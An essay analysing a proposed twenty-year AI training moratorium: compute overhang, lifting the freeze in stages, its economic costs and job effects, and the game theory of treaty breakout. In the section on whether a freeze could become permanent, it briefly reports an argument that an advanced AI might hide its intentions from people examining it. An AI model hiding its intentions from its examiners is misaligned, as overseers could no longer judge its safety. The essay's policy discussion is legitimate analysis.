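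Some of that came from using less precise numbers, which lets chips do arithmetic faster. Designers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go lower. Twenty more years at 35% may well be optimistic, especially for an industry that has lost some of its best customers.

For algorithms, take the slow case from the calculations on shrinking the cap, a 1.3-fold gain each year. Over twenty years:

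chips: 1.35^20 ≈ 404

algorithms: 1.3^20 ≈ 190

together: 404 × 190 ≈ 77,000

A developer with the same budget in 2047 as in 2027 could buy 77,000 times as much effective compute. This sounds enormous, but AI developers are used to enormous numbers. Before the freeze, frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year and algorithms were improving roughly threefold, so effective compute was growing about fifteenfold. At that pace, the jump is worth

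ln(77,000) / ln(15) ≈ 4.2 years of progress.

Other assumptions give the following:

| Yearly gain in chip performance per dollar | Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain in effective compute after 20 years | Years of progress at the pre-freeze pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3-fold | 3,100 | 3.0 |
| 35% | 1.3-fold | 77,000 | 4.2 |
| 49% | 1.3-fold | 550,000 | 4.9 |
| 15% | 3-fold | 6 × 10^10 | 9.1 |
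| 35% | 3-fold | 1.4 × 10^12 | 10.3 |
| 49% | 3-fold | 10^13 | 11.1 |

The assumption about chips makes surprisingly little difference. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, and it is the number researchers know least about.

Even in the worst row, a twenty-year freeze stores up only about eleven years of progress, mainly because growth in spending doesn't accumulate. A company that doesn't build a data centre in 2030 won't have that data centre in 2047. The cost of frontier training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for nearly half of the fifteenfold annual pace of progress, measured in logarithms. A company could spend more in 2047 than it did in 2027, but each tenfold increase in its budget adds only about ten months of progress to the jump.

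But the fifteenfold pace is a questionable benchmark for an early moratorium. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may use up the spare chips within a few years, after which keeping up their growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI investment every year. That investment is already close to 1% of world output, so such growth couldn't continue for long unless AI transformed the economy. If dangerous AI were due only in 2045, the most likely explanation is that a limit like this had slowed progress. If spending stopped growing while chips improved by 35% a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year, and the same 77,000-fold jump would equal eight years of progress. A given overhang therefore takes up more of the remaining time when progress is slower.

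These calculations compare 2047 with the frontier of 2027. The gap between the legal limit and what is possible would be larger, because MIRI's cap is well below today's frontier. There would therefore be an overhang on the first day of the freeze, before anyone had made a better chip. At the chip speed that the treaty's drafters assume, Colossus 2 could do the 10^24 FLOP of training that the cap allows in about eleven minutes, and nearly 12,000 times as much in three months.

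Under a fixed cap, developers use each new algorithm in the models they can legally train, so algorithmic progress raises capability gradually during the freeze. If governments keep lowering the cap to hold capability constant, the unused gains from new algorithms accumulate along with the chips. The policy that best holds AI back would therefore lead to the largest jump in capability when the freeze is lifted.

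### When dangerous AI would arrive

Whether a large overhang leads to dangerous AI as soon as the freeze ends depends on how much work was left to do when the freeze began.

Take a freeze from 2027 to 2047 and a danger that would otherwise have arrived in 2045, after 18 years of normal progress. Let f be the fraction of normal progress that continues during the freeze, counting both what developers use at the time and what they can use as soon as the freeze ends. Twenty years of freeze then produces 20f years' worth of progress, and the time left after lifting is

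18 − 20f years.

| f | Time left after lifting | Dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 years | 2065 |
| 0.25 | 13 years | 2060 |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 2055 |
| 0.75 | 3 years | 2050 |
| 0.9 or more | none | 2047 |

If the 77,000-fold jump is worth 4.2 years of progress over twenty years, f is 0.21 and dangerous AI would arrive around 2061. In the slower world, where the same jump is worth eight years, f is 0.4 and dangerous AI would arrive around 2057. If algorithms improve threefold at the pre-freeze pace, f is just over 0.5 and the arrival date is around 2055.

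If spending had been flat anyway and the freeze slowed neither chips nor algorithms, f would be 1. The freeze would have held back only the final training run, and twenty years of it would have produced two years of delay. With a fixed cap, the delay might be even shorter, because a good enough algorithm could make a legal training run dangerous before 2047. This is the case in which an early moratorium is closest to useless, and a government could end up in it by capping training and neglecting everything else.

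A danger due in 2030 needs only three years of normal progress, so an f of 0.15 is enough for it to arrive as soon as the freeze ends. An f of 0.21 leaves 14 years in the early case but none here. An early moratorium is therefore considerably easier to lift safely than an equally long one imposed at the last minute, though governments couldn't tell which kind they had.

All of this assumes that danger depends only on effective compute and that normal progress resumes on the day of lifting. It might not.

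### Whether there would be a jump at all

People debated this at length in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, opposed a pause partly because she expected chips and ideas to build up during it, then cause a burst of progress when it ended and developers used them all at once. She considered this a serious drawback, but worried more that enforcing a worldwide ban would lead to tyranny.

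Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked at the research group AI Impacts, thought the effect might be smaller. Progress after a pause might catch up with the old trend gradually, and only in part. Dangerous AI would then come later, but the last stretch before it would still be shorter. This worry is weaker than Belrose's, but it still matters because researchers have the most relevant models to study during that last stretch. Another of Belrose's critics said she was attacking a policy nobody had proposed. He agreed that stopping and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but he wanted a pause to lead into permanent rules on dangerous models.

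In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for a technology that something external had halted while its main input kept improving, and that had then risen rapidly back to its old trend. He checked several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress and found no good examples.

The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the war diverted industry, and made no significant progress again until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record climbed extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Progress in optical cables paused and caught up more neatly, but that pause came from a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. The United States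 fully reversed Prohibition, but Heninger couldn't find usable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. Consumption was lower afterwards than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden drop in price.

He also considers nuclear power, whose costs were falling quickly in the 1960s before stricter regulation reversed the trend. Enthusiasts say that sensible rules could make reactors ten times cheaper to build, but none claims the roughly millionfold reduction that the old trend would imply if progress had continued to accumulate despite the regulation.

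This is decent evidence that overhangs aren't the normal result of a pause, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Very few technologies have been through an external halt followed by a full release, so a search could easily find no overhangs even if they usually followed such events. AI also depends unusually heavily on its main input, compute. Using more of it in training improves models fairly predictably, whereas a bigger engine doesn't improve a car nearly as reliably.

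Heninger's explanations are perhaps more useful than the search itself. One is that suppliers suffer when their customers disappear. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved regardless of demand from racing. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs. A freeze that allows inference falls somewhere between these cases.

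A ban also drives away money and people. Investors could return within months of its end, but students who had chosen other careers could not. After twenty years, the engineers who ran the largest training runs of 2026 would be retired or long out of practice, and their successors would never have trained anything above the cap. The successors would have to learn how to keep a single run going across hundreds of thousands of chips while some of them fail. Some algorithms that worked well under the cap would also be disappointing at larger scales. A sensible developer would probably scale up in steps, fixing problems at each one, instead of jumping 77,000-fold in a single run. If each step were tenfold and took nine months, the full increase would take almost four years.

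Developers might need new buildings as well. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If inference had kept the industry large, developers could avoid most of this delay by switching chips from running models to training them. But chips optimised for inference over two decades might not suit training very well. If the industry had shrunk, developers would have to order new capacity and wait for it.

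An instant jump in AI capabilities seems unlikely when the freeze is lifted, but several years of unusually fast progress seem fairly likely if chips kept improving in the meantime. Models that existed when the freeze began could shorten that period by helping to write the software and retrain engineers.

### Lifting a freeze in steps

MIRI's condition for ending the halt is that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which is a matter of judgement. Leaders would also want time to deal with social problems such as mass unemployment, which have no obvious end point. In practice, governments would have to decide at one of the review conferences that it was safe enough to resume.

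Governments could raise a compute cap in steps, as they do with the ceiling on capability in Plan A, instead of removing it all at once. They would allow somewhat larger training runs, let researchers study the resulting models for a while, and then either continue or stop. The first steps after a strict freeze would only bring legal training back to the level of models that people had been using since 2026.

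How long would this take? Suppose governments have held the best legal models at the 2027 level, and now let effective compute grow by a factor of s each year. Meanwhile chips and algorithms keep improving, so what a developer could do with a fixed budget grows by a factor of g. The cap stops mattering when it catches up:

years to lift fully = ln(overhang) / (ln s − ln g)

If chips contribute growth of 35% a year and algorithms contribute 1.3-fold a year, g is about 1.75 and the overhang is 77,000-fold. The cap then catches up in six and a half years if it rises tenfold each year, or in nearly fourteen if it rises fourfold. If algorithms instead contribute threefold a year, g is about 4.05 and the overhang is 1.4 × 10^12. A cap that rises tenfold each year then takes 31 years to catch up, and one that rises fourfold never does, because g is slightly above 4.

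Lifting a freeze slowly only works if the overhang isn't growing quickly. Governments that want to end a freeze gradually need to restrain chips and algorithms both during it and while they raise the cap. They would also have to keep the inspectors and monitored data centres throughout.

The United States and China would also have to keep each other in the agreement. If either used its right to withdraw halfway through, the planned series of increases in the cap would probably collapse, and the remaining overhang would be available to both at once. Both may well be more tempted to leave as the increases approach the level needed for the most valuable systems. An unplanned ending like this is the most likely cause of the sudden jump that Belrose feared, and no schedule for raising the cap can rule it out.

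### Whether the overhang could make a freeze permanent

Matthew Barnett drew a different conclusion from the same overhang. He argued that the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump when it ends. People who foresee the jump will hesitate to end the pause, which makes the jump bigger still. They might extend the pause repeatedly, or lift it so slowly that lifting it makes little difference. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI, with no fixed end date, for more than ten years after it would otherwise have spread. He thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good.

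If chips and algorithms keep improving, a longer freeze does leave a larger overhang, but the overhang grows steadily. On the slower assumptions, if lifting raises the cap tenfold a year, each additional year of freeze adds about four months to the process. A government that found lifting frightening in 2037 would find it more frightening in 2047, but not so frightening that lifting would be hopeless.

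Barnett's case is much stronger on the faster assumptions. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each extra year of freeze adds about a year and a half to the same process. If a government were willing to raise the cap only fourfold a year, the overhang would keep growing even as the freeze was being lifted, and his "very slowly" would be close to "never". Whether an overhang traps a society therefore depends mostly on whether the freeze slows research, and the earlier evidence on that is discouraging but not conclusive.

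The mechanism also works only if voters and officials in the 2040s fear a projected jump in effective compute, after living for twenty years with AI that never got out of hand. Some would, but others would conclude from those two decades that the danger had never existed.

Barnett's second argument is stronger and doesn't depend on overhang. He doubted that anyone could prove an advanced AI system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, because a system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. A treaty that lasts until safety is proven may therefore never end. MIRI's condition is looser than proof, but it could have the same problem, because cautious delegates can always ask for more evidence. Lifting the freeze in stages would help somewhat, because delegates would only have to judge whether the next step is safe, and each step would produce new models they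 could test to decide.

AI Impacts argues that a ban is likely to become permanent because the coalition strong enough to pass it usually still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. Even when governments lift bans, they tend to keep some restrictions, as they did for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms after the 1974 moratorium.

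If bans usually go this way, Belrose's worry and Barnett's partly offset each other. A freeze that governments never fully lift can't cause a sudden jump unless it collapses. This is little comfort to supporters of an early moratorium, because the freeze would keep costing people something every year, long after the reason for it had gone or before it had arrived.

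## What a freeze costs the economy as the years add up

The economic cost of a moratorium in any one year is the gap between a country's GDP and what its GDP would have been without the moratorium. GDP is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. The total cost is the sum of these yearly gaps.

The gap widens because lost growth compounds. If a freeze lowers annual growth by half a percentage point, hardly anyone will notice in the first year. After twenty years, the economy will be almost a tenth smaller than it would have been, and it will stay behind after the freeze ends unless faster growth closes the gap.

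### Freezing training and banning use

The cost depends heavily on whether governments stop companies from training new models or stop people from using AI at all. A ban on use would take away tools that firms already rely on. MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models running, so its cost would be the lost benefits of the better models that companies would otherwise have trained.

Under a training freeze, firms could still get a good deal more out of the models they have. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) wrote that people could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them, run data centres more efficiently and reorganise companies to make better use of AI. He asked how much a freeze would reduce growth under those conditions, and said he hadn't seen a great analysis of the question.

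Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, don't model a freeze, but their framework allows a rough answer. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, so it isn't independent of the AI industry. In the model, AI's effect on productivity is the product of three numbers:

share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work where people use it × gain each time they do

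For mid-2026, they estimate that AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or about 1.4% of all work. A training freeze would hold the 14% roughly steady, but use could spread to all of that work, ten times as much as today. That would be slightly more than the 12% of work that AI does by 2030 in their "substantial change" scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. The 14% is probably too low, because it counts only tasks for which people already make significant use of Anthropic's model, Claude.

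These gains eventually run out once firms have adopted whatever is worth adopting. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, compared generative AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after each reached the mass market, 40–50% of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed sharply. In his projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, AI's boost to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, falls to about half that by the end of the 2030s, and settles below 0.04 percentage points. A forecast in ProMarket also shows the gains slowing, with AI adding $1.5 trillion to US output within five years and another $500 billion after that.

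Arnon's projection assumes that AI keeps improving, so under a freeze the gains would probably taper sooner. A freeze that began in 2027 would cost little while firms were still learning to use the models of 2026. It would cost more in the 2030s, when firms would otherwise have moved on to better models.

### Twenty years of slower growth

Suppose a freeze lowers yearly growth by d. After t years, output falls short of the path without a freeze by

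1 − e^(−dt)

and the total loss over T years, measured in years of output, is

T − (1 − e^(−dT)) / d.

| Growth lost each year | Output in the twentieth year | Total loss over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2% lower | 0.2 years of output |
| 0.5 points | 9.5% lower | 1.0 years of output |
| 1.5 points | 26% lower | 2.7 years of output |

A loss of 1.0 years of output means that, over two decades, the economy gives up as much as it would normally produce in one year. For comparison, the economist Charles Jones estimates that lockdowns and other public health measures cost the United States around 4% of GDP at the height of the Covid pandemic, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). A freeze that lowered growth by half a point each year would reach that level after about eight years and then exceed it, while one that lowered growth by a tenth of a point wouldn't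 reach it within twenty.

A constant loss of growth is a simplification, and a loss that rises over time is probably closer to how a training freeze would work. If the loss of growth started at zero in 2027 and rose steadily to one percentage point by 2047, output in the last year would still be 9.5% lower, but the total output lost would be about 0.65 years' worth instead of 1.0.

The sum also leaves out the other uses of money no longer spent on AI. AI investment is now close to 1% of world output. If a freeze halved it, about a tenth of one year's world output would become available for other purposes over twenty years. That is half of the total loss in the top row of the table, but only a very small share of the loss in the bottom row.

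### Where the growth rates come from

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Almost all of them compare a world with AI to a world without it, so they overstate the cost of a freeze that leaves existing models in use.

The lowest estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the savings it brings. He takes 20% of US tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by about 27%, and labour is a bit over half of their total cost. This gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07 points a year. GDP would rise somewhat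 more, since firms invest more when they become more productive.

Arnon uses the same method but counts 40% of the economy as exposed, mainly because he includes tasks where AI could do only 50–90% of the work. He estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. These three estimates are the basis for the 0.1-point row.

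Much of the economic gain that Arnon projects from AI would remain under a training freeze. He assumes that AI's savings on labour costs will grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and that the share of GDP affected by AI will grow from 10% to 15%, partly because exposed industries are growing faster than the rest. If a freeze kept the savings at 25%, about 60% of the long-run gain would remain. If it also kept the affected share at 10%, about 40% would remain. On his figures, a twenty-year training freeze would leave output in 2047 only 1% to 1.5% lower than it would otherwise be.

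The middle row is close to what economists expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast was 2.5% annual growth, about half a point above the usual government and private forecasts, though AI may not account for all of that half-point. If AI progress were very rapid, which they gave a 14% chance, they expected 3.5% growth by 2050, 1.5 points above the usual forecasts. Their 80% ranges for growth in that case ran from 1% to 7%.

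The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues allow an estimate for a training freeze in particular. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks by 2030, people use it for 40% of that work, and the gain each time is 0.45 (in logarithms). Now suppose capability and the gain stay at their mid-2026 levels, while use spreads to the same 40%:

without a freeze: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054

with a freeze: 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.35 ≈ 0.020

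Under the freeze, a little over a third of the effect remains. GDP in 2030 would be about 3% above the path without AI instead of 8.3%, a loss of roughly 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. In the "modest change" scenario, the same calculation gives a loss of just over 0.1 points a year. Both calculations assume that the freeze starts in mid-2026 and that GDP rises in proportion to the product, which is only roughly true of the model's results. A later freeze would leave better AI models in use.

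The top and bottom rows of the table are therefore both plausible for the next few years. But an extra 1.5 points of growth a year for two decades would make the economy 35% larger, which is close to a transformation in itself. If transformative AI were not due until the 2040s, AI would probably add less than that in the meantime. The early moratorium would therefore probably reduce growth by between 0.1 and 0.5 points a year, at least until the last few years before transformative AI was due.

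Current data don't settle the matter. US productivity, measured as output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but by only 2.1% over the full year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March the Bureau revised its average for the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The average for the last decade was 1.8%, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Productivity growth has perhaps picked up by a few tenths of a point, but some of that happened before most firms had heard of ChatGPT, and an increase of that size is consistent with either of the first two rows. Korinek and colleagues think the data also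 fit the start of a much larger increase, because their scenarios barely differ until after 2027.

### When the large losses would come

The highest estimates describe transformative AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment in chips and research produces effective compute, effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. On its default settings, the world economy is growing by 30% a year by 2035. The model may overestimate growth because it leaves out limits on training data, but it may also underestimate growth because it leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields. Ege Erdil, its lead author, says he doesn't expect growth that fast so soon. *GATE* lets users cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation, so researchers could use it to estimate the cost of a moratorium directly.

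Growth like this would be very expensive to miss, but a freeze only misses it from the year it would have begun. Suppose that ordinary AI adds half a point of growth that the freeze prevents, and that transformative AI would add ten points from the year it arrives. Ten points is well below the figure from *GATE*, and also below the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which the economy grows by 15.4% a year by 2030 instead of 2%. A freeze from 2027 to 2047 then costs the following:

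| Year transformative AI would have arrived | Output in 2047 | Total loss, 2027–2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 82% lower | 9.0 years of output |
| 2037 | 65% lower | 4.2 years of output |
| 2045 | 25% lower | 1.1 years of output |
| After 2047 | 9.5% lower | 1.0 years of output |

While it lasts, an early moratorium costs about an eighth as much as an equally long one that holds back transformative AI from 2030. In the 2045 case, the total loss is 1.1 years of output. The first eighteen years account for 0.8 of that, all from missing ordinary gains such as better office software and faster programming.

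However, the cost of an early moratorium continues after governments lift it. If chips and algorithms improve slowly during the freeze, transformative AI might arrive around 2061 instead of 2045, as in the earlier calculation of the overhang. Output in 2061 would then be more than 80% below what it would have been without the freeze. Most of the economic cost could therefore fall in the years after the moratorium ends, which a total that stops in 2047 leaves out. A leakier freeze, under which transformative AI arrived in 2047, would cost far less but would delay the danger by only two years.

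Economists usually discount losses in the distant future. At 3% a year, a dollar lost in 2045 counts for about 59 cents in 2027, which favours a policy whose largest costs come late. The size of those late losses also depends on transformative AI going well, and the growth models leave out catastrophe. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would cause human extinction, there would be no output in 2061 for a freeze to reduce.

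### The shock at the start

A freeze would also do some damage immediately, because so much current spending depends on the expectation of better models. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, with the AI boom offsetting the harm from expensive oil and gas, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. If a freeze halved AI investment and nothing replaced it, world spending would fall by about 0.5% of output. That would slow growth noticeably but wouldn't cause a global recession on its own. Even if redeploying the money and workers took two years, the direct loss would be about 0.01 years of output, far less than the loss from two decades of slower growth.

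Share prices would fall much further. Few estimates of what a pause would cost have been published. The most detailed is *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) by Bayesian Investor, a blogger who was worried about their own AI shares. It assumes that an international agency imposes a two-year pause at the start of 2028, cutting spending on AI training by 90% and slowing progress fivefold. In this scenario, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, immediately falls 27.8%, a loss of $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later.

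| Group of companies | Immediate change | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | −69% | −64% |
| Chip makers | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12% | −1% |

The length of the pause makes little difference. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. The drop depends more on the assumptions about how central AI is to growth and how much of its value requires new training runs. Varying those two assumptions together gives a range of 19% to 36%.

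These numbers are one investor's judgement, and some of the assumptions behind them are extreme. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, growth without a pause climbs to 30% a year by 2040, and yearly revenue in the fastest-growing part of the AI sector reaches $200 trillion. The implied loss in the AI sector's market value is $840 trillion, more than eleven times the model's starting value for the whole index. The author says the growth path is meant to reflect what markets would predict in 2028, and that some of the assumptions will prove wrong. A fall of roughly a quarter is believable, but the model is weak evidence for any precise figure.

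Adding the fall in share prices to the lost output would count some of the loss twice, because a share price is largely an estimate of future profits. One commenter on the essay objected that it seems to confuse the market with the economy, and that investors who leave AI companies put their money into something else.

In an early moratorium, the immediate fall in asset prices would depend on when investors in 2027 expected transformative AI. If they expected it by 2032, prices would collapse just as far whether it was really due then or in 2045. But if it was due in 2045, those investors would have found out during the 2030s, even without a freeze, that they had paid too much. The freeze would bring forward a crash that was coming anyway, and people would probably blame the freeze for it.

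Debt is a more serious concern than share prices because defaults can bring down a bank, which shareholders' losses rarely do. The IMF already warns about AI-related borrowing, and one of its officials listed an AI-related fall in stock markets among the risks to the financial system. A freeze would cut the income of companies that borrowed to build data centres. They could still earn money by running existing models, and lower prices for computing power would attract some new customers. Whether that would cover the interest depends on how much they had borrowed and how suddenly the freeze arrived, so governments could reduce the risk by announcing it well in advance.

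Shareholders and staff of AI companies, lenders, builders of data centres, and countries that export chips and related equipment would bear most of the initial losses. The exporters would suffer because the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of that equipment. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate those costs.

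Taxpayers would bear some of the longer-run cost. In very preliminary work, Arnon estimates that AI could reduce US federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, and a training freeze would give up part of that reduction.

Most of the long-run loss would be spread thinly over everyone and hard to see. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that when one region blocks a technology, people there can see what they are missing by looking at other regions. A worldwide freeze would leave no other region to compare with.

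### Harms a freeze would avoid

A freeze also prevents the harms that better AI would have done. Of these, researchers have come closest to measuring job losses, and the losses measured so far are small. Arnon found that employment in occupations that AI can do entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021, but these occupations make up only about 1% of US jobs. In occupations where AI can do 90–99% of the work, job growth has slowed significantly since 2022. Interest rates also rose steeply that year, so AI may not be the main cause. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted.

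Forecasts of job losses are much larger. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect AI to remove about 10 million Americans from the workforce by 2050 if progress is rapid. ProMarket forecasts that AI will eliminate around 20 million jobs over the longer term. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 11.9% of all US workers and nearly one in five "cognitive" workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) are unemployed by 2030.

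Without a freeze, AI raises GDP by 32% in that scenario, but almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Total labour income hardly changes, because AI lowers wages for cognitive workers by 11.5% and raises them by 34% for everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers. A freeze would therefore protect cognitive workers at the expense of shareholders and manual workers. Governments could instead let AI develop and compensate cognitive workers with transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale have no precedent as a response to new technology.

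A training freeze would prevent only some of these job losses, because firms would go on adopting existing models. That adoption would limit the freeze's economic cost, but it would also continue to displace workers. If transformative AI were decades away, the freeze would avoid few job losses in its early years, for the same reason that it would forgo little output.

The benefit of preventing misuse is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would help limit misuse such as cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but they don't say how much damage it would prevent in a typical year. Criminals could keep using existing models, so the benefit would come only from denying them better ones. That might reduce losses from ordinary fraud and hacking by a modest amount each year. Preventing a pandemic designed with a future model's help could be worth more than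 the entire cost of the freeze, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such a pandemic is.

Jones compares lost output with a small chance of an enormous loss. US regulators generally value preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person. US output per person is around $86,000 a year. By this standard, a freeze that costs 1.0 years of output is worth it if it lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points, before counting any deaths the delay itself causes. The required reduction is about 0.2 points if the freeze lowers annual growth by 0.1 points, and 2.3 points if it lowers annual growth by 1.5 points. Regulators designed the $10 million figure for small risks to a limited number of people, and it excludes the value of future generations. Including them would lower the required reduction further.

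## Why the pressure to break the agreement changes over time

A freeze lasts only while the governments in it would rather keep it than break it. Their choice depends partly on how dangerous they think the next model is and partly on whether anyone would catch them building it in time to stop them. Both can change a great deal over twenty years.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both cooperated, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat. In a stag hunt, a player gains by cheating only if the other cheats too. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each go after a hare if they expect the other to leave.

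People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks this can make it seem more hopeless than it is. In his example, a country's leaders see a 50% chance of human extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60% if their rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. He doesn't put numbers on the outcomes in which people survive. Suppose the leaders value a world run by their own country at 100, a world run by their rival at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected values for one country are then:

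| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) / 2 = 33 |

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because its payoff is 33 rather than 16. If the rival holds back, the country should also hold back, for a payoff of 63 rather than 50. Holding back is the better choice in that case even without a treaty or threat of punishment, because winning the race carries a 50% chance of killing everyone, including the winners. This is a stag hunt, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith warns that leaders who assume their rival will cheat may cause it to do so.

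### Leaders who think the danger is decades away

Now suppose the leaders think the risk of extinction is only 2% if either side rushes and 1% if both hold back. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 98 and holding back is worth 69.3. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 68.6 and holding back is worth 39.2. Rushing is now better whatever the rival does, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

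The game is barely a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint beats a mutual race by less than one point. The economic growth lost to a freeze could outweigh that margin, in which case the leaders might prefer the race. Carlsmith similarly argues that people who don't believe in the risk at all would rush whatever others did, and wouldn't want an agreement even if it bound everyone.

How convinced do leaders have to be? Say they give a probability x that Carlsmith's figures are right, and otherwise expect no danger. Holding back is then the best reply to restraint if

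70 − 7x > 100 − 50x,

which means x has to be above about 70%. If they valued a shared world at 90 instead of 70, 24% would be enough. Leaders who don't much mind sharing the future with their rival therefore need far less evidence of danger.

These calculations assume that whoever rushes ahead gains control of the world, which doesn't fit an early moratorium. If transformative AI is decades away, the next model brings better software and perhaps a modest military advantage, which a rival who found out could soon match. Both the danger and the reward for cheating are therefore smaller. In the early years, governments would probably be more tempted to ask for looser rules than to risk a secret programme.

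The temptation to break the agreement grows as the technology it holds back gets closer. If leaders see the danger growing too, they return to a stag hunt, in which each prefers to keep the agreement as long as the others do. But profits and weapons are easier to imagine than a failure of alignment, and during a freeze nobody trains the models that might provide a warning. The agreement could be most at risk when leaders have noticed how valuable the next systems would be but still think those systems would be safe.

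### When one violation ends the game

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they expect to keep meeting. Suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats, and then races for ever. Let C be the yearly value of mutual restraint, R the value of a mutual race and T the value of cheating on a rival that holds back. Let δ be the weight a government gives next year compared with this one. Cooperation lasts if

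C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause with illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for each side if all keep the agreement (C), 1.0 if all break it (R), and 3.2 for a side that breaks it while the others comply (T). With these values, cooperation can hold only if governments value next year's payoff at least 0.32 times as much as this year's (δ ≥ 0.32). Most governments value next year at least a third as much as this one, so cooperation should hold.

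This reasoning fits the first years of a moratorium that begins early. If China discovers that an American company has trained an illegal model, it can retaliate before the model gives anyone a decisive advantage. But once superintelligence is within reach, a single successful violation could kill everyone or leave the violator too powerful to punish. Either outcome would eliminate the future rounds that made cooperation worthwhile.

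Governments then have to catch a violation before it succeeds. The relevant quantity is breakout time, the time a party needs to build a dangerous system once it decides to break the agreement. The others can stop it only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

In Gan's model, a country that cheats gets R if inspectors catch it in time and T if they don't. Cheating stops being worthwhile on average once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32%, the same fraction as before. That threshold is surprisingly low, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would have to find violations six times as fast, which under Gan's cost assumptions would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

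### How breakout time shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, simulates a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The pause begins when AI can already automate the engineering work of AI research. Both countries stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

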